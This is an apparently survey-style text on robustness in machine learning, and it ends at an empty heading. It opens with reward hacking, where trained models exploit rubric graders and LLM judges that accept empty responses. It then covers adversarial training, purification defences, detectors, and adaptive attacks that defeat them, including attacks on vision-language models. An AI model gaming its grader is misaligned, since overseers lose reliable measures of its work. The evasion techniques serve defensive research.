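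When a grader follows a written list of criteria, or rubric, models learn to satisfy its wording while their answers get worse overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice, but each step then provides less information about what a good answer is. *RubricArmor*'s own method is meant to repair faulty criteria before training begins, and it can be combined with the random omissions.

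### Retraining on discovered errors

A more direct repair is to collect the answers that fool the grader and train it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a new judge from Qwen2.5-7B. It accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. But the ordinary examples account for most of that improvement. A judge that others had trained from the same model on those 160,000 examples alone accepted only 1.1%.

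Training the judge on the fragments had little effect on its ordinary accuracy, which fell from 95.00% to 94.45% on VerifyBench and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version. None of the empty responses in the test appeared in the training data, but they were of the same general kind as the fragments, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a model trained against the new judge found a different kind of error.

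Developers can therefore repeat the process, collecting new human comparisons of the model's latest answers and retraining the grader each time. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ from each round add up, splitting the training into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by

$$\beta d \log k.$$

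Going from one round to two adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Doubling to four rounds adds the same amount again, as does doubling to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Each round needs new human judgements, and under the estimate, more rounds don't change the loss from ordinary noise. Automated searches can find some errors before training exposes them. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that looks for answers that one grader scores highly and others don't, but it will miss any error that all the graders share.

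## Adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by collecting responses of the kind that fooled it and training it to reject them. In adversarial training, developers do something similar at every training step. They attack the current network, then train it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The method has withstood years of stronger attacks, but it only partly solves the problem. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained this way, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when attacks stay within the usual limit on how much they can change each image.

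### Training on the worst case

Standard training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(w,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on a network whose weights are fixed, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the total loss were close to zero, no permitted change to a training image could fool the network. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with $k$ steps of projected gradient descent on each image in a batch. They then take a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

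This update treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

A made-up classifier with two inputs shows the effect of changing the objective. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, with $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$, and let the score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with positive weights. On unaltered inputs, the score favours the correct answer by $w_1 + 0.1w_2$, so standard training raises both weights. An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 can reduce this margin to $0.8w_1 - 0.1w_2$. Adversarial training therefore raises $w_1$ but pushes $w_2$ to zero. The second input predicts the label perfectly, but the attacker can reverse its sign. Ilyas and colleagues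 call such an input a non-robust feature.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at a large perturbation budget, the networks resisted that single-step attack but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, within a total budget of 8/255.

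### The cost of each step

An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to compute the loss and backward once to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward run, so training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation, or about 8 times as much for Mądry and colleagues, who used 7 steps.

That rule slightly overstates the compute needed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in their own training. A full backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs, but an attack needs only the gradient for the image, which takes about as much as one. An ordinary training step is therefore equivalent to about three forward runs, and each attack step to about two. With ten attack steps and a few extra runs for their version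 of the loss, the total was 27 forward runs, or 9 times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with 11 times under the rule.

Single-step attacks would take much less computation than multi-step ones, and with some adjustments they can work. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used them to train a small network that reaches 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of the much larger network from Mądry and colleagues. But single-step training is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training.

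### Weighing clean loss against stability

Mądry and colleagues' objective contains no separate term for unaltered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that an attacked classifier can be wrong in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify that input correctly but lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change flips the answer. The shares of such inputs add up:

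$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In the form that developers use for several categories, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, the loss for one example is roughly

$$L(w,x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} D\big(p_w(x),\, p_w(x+\delta)\big),$$

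where $p_w(x)$ stands for the network's probabilities for all the categories and $D$ is the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stability, usually at some cost in clean accuracy. Since the second term doesn't use the label, developers can also compute it for unlabelled images.

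RobustBench lists networks of the same design trained with each method. The one from Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. For TRADES, the figures are 15.1% and 31.8%. TRADES therefore gave up about 2 points of clean accuracy and removed 11 points of boundary error. (Its developers used a very slightly smaller budget, 7.9/255.)

### Robust accuracy since 2018

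The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, as RobustBench recorded it in April 2026. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
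| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | other photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | other photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two entries from 2020 come from the same paper and use the same design, so they show the effect of extra data most clearly. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. From 2021, developers increasingly used synthetic images from generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Image quality mattered as well as quantity, since the 2023 network did better with 50 million images from an improved generator than the 2021 network did with 100 million. With the same 100 million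 synthetic images, robust accuracy also rose with network size, from 58.50% for a small 18-layer network to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

The 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. Adding MeanSparse to it raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered that to 73.10%, so the modified network ranks second. Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by more than 20 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 over the next four years.

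### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in step size, then falls even as robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. In standard training, developers can usually continue long after the network fits every training example without making it worse on new ones. To avoid the decline in adversarial training, they can check robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from the peak.

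With this remedy, Mądry and colleagues' method did about as well as the later variants, including TRADES. On RobustBench, the network from Rice and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, against 53.08% for TRADES, though the Rice network is also twice as wide. Some of the 9-point gain between the first two rows of the table therefore probably came from stopping training at a better moment rather than from the new objective. Overfitting would also explain much of the benefit of synthetic images, because a network that rarely sees the same image twice has little chance to memorise its training set.

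### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In one of their models, the examples in each category are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions. With suitable noise, a single example is enough for high clean accuracy, but no learning method can produce a robust classifier from fewer than roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples.

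A numerical example shows the reason. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. The pattern of signs in one category is the reverse of the pattern in the other. A simple learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second category, averages all the examples, and uses the average as its weights. The attacker may change each value by 0.5.

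| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 87% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a new clean input, the noise largely cancels out while the small correct part adds up over 3,072 values. But an attacker knows the weights and can exploit the noisy ones too. More examples average out this noise, which leaves less for the attacker to exploit. Real images aren't normally distributed, so the $\sqrt{d}$ factor doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, but the gains from extra images on RobustBench agree with the general result that more examples improve robustness.

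### Why it needs larger networks

A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points, but keeping the box of permitted changes around each point on the correct side can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a very small network to classify handwritten digits. The network was accurate after standard training, but when trained against projected gradient descent, it gave the same answer for every image. The loss on attacked images fell as they doubled the network's size.

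Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a general lower bound. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the noise in their labels. Under fairly mild conditions on the network, and if the data are spread out enough for concentration of measure to apply, its score must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

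$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, but the rate at which the output changes with the input is then about $\sqrt{d}$. A smooth fit, whose output changes little when the input changes little, needs about $nd$ parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million, and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters. The similar size of these numbers may be a coincidence, because natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, and with 20 dimensions the same formula gives only 1 million parameters. Having enough parameters is also necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one, so a network that has enough can still be fragile.

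Even with enough data and a large enough network, training may fail to find weights that make a classifier robust. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. An accurate but fragile classifier is easy to learn for this task, but no efficient algorithm from a broad class, which covers most methods that learn from averages over the data, can find a robust one. The task is artificial, so the proof does not show that the same obstacle exists for photographs.

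### How far more scale would go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and their quality. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, in more than 200 runs. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Writing $F$ for the FID, $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of images, one of their fitted laws is

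$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{s}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{r}.$$

The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is the loss that remains however large both become, though better images lower it. The law also predicted the results well for two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit.

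The law implies an optimal balance between network size and amount of data for a given amount of computation. With 100 times as much computation, developers should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the leading network of 2023 was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network processed 500 million images during training, drawn mainly from the 300 million synthetic ones.

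But the law also predicts that further scaling will bring little. Even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which the researchers estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates to nearly a billion times more computation, and to better images than any generator produced. It also assumes WideResNets and the same training method. The 90% limit is only approximate, since a second formula that fits the data well gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. There is stronger support for the conclusion that this method needs a very large amount of computation long before it reaches 90%.

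### Altered images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether changes within the 8/255 limit leave the correct label intact. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and had three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classify the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original category, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some were too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another category.

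Assuming the three raters would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling the scaling law predicts. The agreement is suggestive, but the study was small and the raters knew the research. They also misclassified some of the unaltered originals, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before any attack.

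The result still changes how to read the leaderboard, because about 7 percentage points of the network's 26.3% error rate on attacked images come from images that arguably no longer deserve their label. The other 19 points come from images that people can still recognise. After removing the invalid images, the researchers put the network's robust accuracy at 79.49% and the human average at 96.46%.

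These images came from attacks on a very robust network, which probably relies on patterns closer to the ones people use. An attack on such a network has to change those patterns, so it is more likely to affect people as well. Attacks within the same limit on ordinary networks seldom affect people.

### Where the protection ends

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to a particular set of changes, and that resistance can weaken quickly outside the set. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It was over 89% accurate against their strongest attack within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack slightly exceeded it. This is likely because the digit images are almost purely black and white, so a network can learn to ignore any change too small to cross a threshold, but not a slightly larger change that crosses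 it.

Training a network to resist changes measured by one distance also doesn't guarantee protection against changes measured by another. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 never includes large changes to a few pixels, which the usual $\ell_2$ limit allows. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit network also resisted large $\ell_2$ changes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) later tested it with other attacks and found that much smaller $\ell_2$ changes could make it misclassify images.

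Developers can train against several distance measures at once, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that such a network was less robust to each kind of change than one trained for that kind alone. It would also be unprepared for changes left out of its training. Adversarial training requires developers to describe an attack and generate examples of it as the network trains. They can do this easily for small pixel changes, but covering everything a phisher might do to a logo is much harder.

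### Vision-language encoders

Training a large vision-language model adversarially from the start would be extremely expensive. Researchers instead briefly train a finished vision encoder, usually the one from CLIP, on attacked images. Developers can then put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, compare two earlier ways of doing this. One, TeCoA, uses the min-max objective with written category names as the labels. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimises

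$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big\| f_w(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2,$$

which keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the one the original encoder gave the clean image. Their own method, CARE, trains one encoder in each way, draws the two together during training and averages their weights.

The next table shows the accuracy of CLIP encoders trained on ImageNet with two budgets. Each figure is the average of ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on 13 other image collections.

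| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 70.1% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| CARE | 2/255 | 72.2% | 56.2% | 35.3% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 64.7% | 51.5% | 38.1% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.8% | 49.2% | 32.9% |
| CARE | 4/255 | 70.2% | 56.1% | 40.8% |

All three methods give moderate resistance to an encoder that had none. The table also shows that protection fades when attacks exceed the training budget, most clearly for FARE, whose accuracy falls from 44.6% to 18.6% when the attack budget doubles. Of the three methods, CARE has the highest accuracy at each training budget, both on clean images and under attack, though the original CLIP is more accurate on clean images. On a smaller CLIP encoder, CARE had clearly better clean accuracy, but its overall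 robust accuracy was 25.5%, slightly below the 26.0% of the best earlier method.

The protection carries over to models that generate text. Nguyen and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA 1.5-7B, an open model, and tested it on a standard set of questions about images. With the original encoder, accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean images to 0.0% under attack at 4/255. With the CARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy was 66.3% on clean images and 34.8% under attack.

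*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined FARE's objective with a term that keeps each attacked image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. The resulting encoder, DAFT, was trained on COCO, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. Over 11 image collections, the original CLIP had 76.4% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. DAFT scored 57.4% on clean images, 38.9% at 2/255 and 23.0% at 4/255. FARE, trained on the same photographs, scored 58.3%, 37.7% and 21.6%, so the captions added only a little robustness.

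The choice of training images may matter more than these refinements. Both groups trained TeCoA at 4/255 and tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same attack budget. Its robust accuracy was 37.1% after training on ImageNet and 21.0% after training on COCO. The groups also used different training settings, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

Memory is another obstacle for large networks. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained a vision transformer and found that 5% of its parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Their method, SAFT, identifies these parameters in one pass through the training images and then updates only them. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was more robust to all four attacks they tried than a network with all its parameters updated. SAFT saves memory but not computation, because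 every step still computes the full gradient.

The selected parameters don't seem to be specific to robustness. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% of parameters lowered both accuracies by only about 3 to 4 points.

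## Defences at prediction time and how defences are tested

Unlike adversarial training, some defences leave the network unchanged and act when it receives an input. They clean the input, look for signs of an attack, or combine the answers of several models. Many did well in their developers' own tests but then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested.

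### Cleaning the input

A cleaning step $g$ changes the input $x$ before it reaches the classifier $f$, so the final answer is $f(g(x))$. Simple versions blur the image, compress it as a JPEG file or round each colour value to one of a few levels. This is meant to destroy the attacker's small, precisely arranged change but leave the object recognisable.

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a made-up classifier with one input has the score $s(x) = 0.55 - x$ and answers "A" when the score is positive. The input 0.52 is an A, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. Without a defence, the attacker raises it to 0.57 and the score falls to −0.02. If the developer rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it, 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to the input doesn't affect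 the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the attacker may still change the input to 0.57, which now rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of −0.05, so the classifier still gets it wrong.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, kept the cleaning step when computing the classifier's answer but ignored it when computing the gradient:

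$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, this gives a gradient of −1, so the attack raises the input and finds the error. The method needs more steps than usual because each gradient is slightly wrong, but it works as long as the cleaned input stays close to the original.

### How common gradient masking was

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference whose developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits each original paper had set. Four of the seven ended up with 0% accuracy. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

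| Cause of the masking | Example | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| An operation without a useful gradient | Rounding the input | Replace the operation with a smooth one when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing the image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation | Adjusting the input in many steps before classifying it | Search directly among inputs that the adjustment leaves unchanged |

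The paper also lists warning signs. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or an attack that doesn't use the gradient may beat one that does. Random search may find errors that a gradient attack missed. A larger budget may not make an attack succeed more often, and the classifier may keep some accuracy even when the budget is unlimited. In each case, an attack does worse than it should, so something must be obstructing it.

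Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, all of which their developers had tested with adaptive attacks. They did this by working out separately for each defence what an attacker would have to optimise.

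### Cleaning with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are networks trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean inputs, a method they called DiffPure. They first mix the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\eta$,

$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta,$$

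and then let the diffusion model remove the noise. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly ten times a change of 8/255. The noise should drown out the attacker's change while leaving the main shapes visible. With too little noise, the attack survives. With too much, the diffusion model may rebuild the wrong object, and *DiffAttack* (2023) confirmed that clean accuracy falls as the process gets longer.

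The method works with an existing classifier and makes no assumption about the attack. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the adversarially trained networks they compared it with. But the method is hard to test because cleaning runs a network dozens of times, and computing an exact gradient normally requires storing every step in memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used an approximation. Lee and Kim (2023) computed fuller gradients and measured 46.84%, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83%.

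In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved only the image after each cleaning step and recomputed the rest when needed. This roughly doubles the time but keeps memory use constant. They tested two diffusion cleaners and an energy-based one, which moves the image in 1,500 small steps towards images that a network rates as likely. The table gives results for 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with predictions averaged over 50 cleanings. The approximate attack ignores the cleaner when computing the gradient, as in the rounding example.

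| Cleaner | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, approximate gradient | Robust accuracy, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Second diffusion cleaner | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based cleaner | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Without a cleaner, the classifier was 95.10% accurate on these images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression because those filters barely change the image. It doesn't work here because a diffusion model substantially changes even a clean image.

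A robust accuracy of about 42% is far better than the 0% of an ordinary network, but it only matches the adversarially trained networks of 2018. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that cleaning moved attacked images further from the originals, from an average $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, so the protection doesn't come from restoring the original image. They identify two other sources. If the random noise is the same each time, the cleaner maps similar inputs to nearly the same output, which shrinks the attacker's change. The noise also varies between runs, and this affects the output far more than the attacker's change does, so the attacker has trouble finding a good direction in which to change the image, even after averaging over many draws.

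*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separated these effects by letting the attacker know the random noise in advance. According to Liu and Wei, this reduced robust accuracy to 16.8%. A real attacker can't know noise that the defender draws later, so that figure understates robust accuracy against a single attempt. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time and may need only one success.

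How well cleaning works also depends on the diffusion model's training data and the kind of attack. Du and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.65% with a cleaner trained on photographs of food, and 37.89% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. *TARO* (2026) tested two diffusion cleaners against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes across larger areas of the image, and robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. That result is not comparable with the others because DiffBreak doesn't keep to the usual pixel limit.

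### Detecting attacked inputs

When a detector flags an input as a likely attack, the system can refuse to answer or pass the input to a person. An attacker who knows about the detector needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores as normal. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, mostly by optimising the attack for a normal detector score as well as a wrong classification.

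The two conditions can pull the search in opposite directions. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) handles this by removing the conflicting part of each step. If $u$ is the gradient for fooling the classifier and $v$ the gradient of the detector's score, the attack moves along

$$u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

which, for a small step, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

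Recent work on vision-language models often assumes that attackers don't know about the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) adds weak and strong noise to an image and measures how far CLIP's embedding moves each time. It also checks whether slight distortions change the predicted probabilities. If the combined score is high, it corrects the embedding using the average embedding of ten noisy copies. On images that CLIP classifies correctly, the detector flagged 93.24% of those attacked at 1/255 and 4.56% of clean ones.

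That false alarm rate would be a serious problem if a person had to check every flagged image. If one image in 1,000 had been attacked, the detector would flag about 930 attacked images and 45,600 harmless ones in every million, so only 2% of the alarms would be real. False alarms do much less harm in Malik and colleagues' method, because a flag only triggers a correction. Its clean accuracy averaged 65.38% over 12 image collections, compared with 66.52% for CLIP alone.

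CLIP with the defence was 58.47% accurate under attack at a budget of 1/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, while CLIP alone scored 3.40% and 0.02%. Accuracy that doesn't fall as the budget grows is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. It happens here because the researchers made the altered images by attacking CLIP without the defence, and larger changes are easier to detect. They argue that this attack is realistic when attackers can download CLIP but don't know what a particular user has added to it. The figures don't measure how well the defence would do against an attacker who does know.

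### Combining several models

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and averages their scores or takes a vote. If three networks each misclassified 10% of attacked images independently, a majority vote would be wrong on only 2.8%. But networks trained on similar data tend to have similar weaknesses, and an attacker can look for an input that fools at least two at once. In practice, the attacker treats the ensemble as one large network and follows the gradient of its combined score. The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke included several ensembles. (Developers also combine a robust network with an ordinary one for a different reason, to keep clean accuracy high.)

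In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble built from a single network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and several of its layers make predictions. A rule similar to taking the median combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked to people like the target category, which seemed to indicate that the network relied on the patterns people use.

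Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated it in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that its randomness and combination rule severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100. Realistic-looking changes are therefore not reliable evidence of robustness.

### What a fixed test can catch

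Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum test that needs no tuning. Croce and colleagues describe its four parts, each of which runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first is projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size. The second does the same but maximises a different loss,

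$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{c\neq y} z_c}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can make the ordinary loss so close to zero that its gradient is lost in rounding, but it leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong category, and the fourth is Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

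RobustBench ranks only defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that use randomness, or that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These rules exclude diffusion cleaners like DiffPure. For the defences that RobustBench accepts, AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable.

The fixed test has been too weak in cases where other attacks produced lower figures. K-Winners-Take-All, for example, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, which makes the network's output jump abruptly and its gradient misleading. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%. Square Attack had found errors amounting to over 10 percentage points that the gradient attacks had missed, which is one of the warning signs that the test might be too weak. The RobustBench researchers therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starting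 points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

The next table lists three defences that developers added to networks already trained adversarially. It gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
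| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Adding MeanSparse or a neural ODE block seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack each network scored slightly lower than it had without the addition. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which also removes part of the gradient, so the adapted attack replaced that operation when computing the gradient. The neural ODE block passes features through a long simulated process, and altered images made on the network without the block were enough to attack the network with it.

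### Tests designed since then

A fixed test can also fail because its attack has the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every category a second, "dummy" version and trains the network to put attacked images there. If the network answers "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 3.0 for dummy cat and 1.5 for dog. An attack designed only to push "cat" below some other category has succeeded by its own measure, but the system still correctly reports "cat". To cause an error, the attacker has to raise "dog" above both versions of "cat". An attack with that goal lowered the defence's robust accuracy to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

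Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, argue that robustness shouldn't be equated with accuracy under a particular attack, and they propose a measure to complement such tests. It uses one gradient per image to calculate how closely the areas the network is sensitive to match the image's visible edges, and it needs only a few unlabelled photographs. Across 38 models, it ranked 83.72% of pairs in the same order as attack-based tests, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It ranked five large vision-language models in under two minutes.

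That makes the score useful for choosing which models to test thoroughly, but relying on it alone has two problems. The rankings it was checked against come from projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, so agreement with them can't reveal errors that those attacks miss. The score also relies on the gradient, which a defence can distort. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* had gradients that looked meaningful to people but was still easy to break, so a score based on how gradients look might overrate a defence like it. In a small study of clothing images, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, similarly found that networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and gradient patterns during an attack.

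### Randomised smoothing

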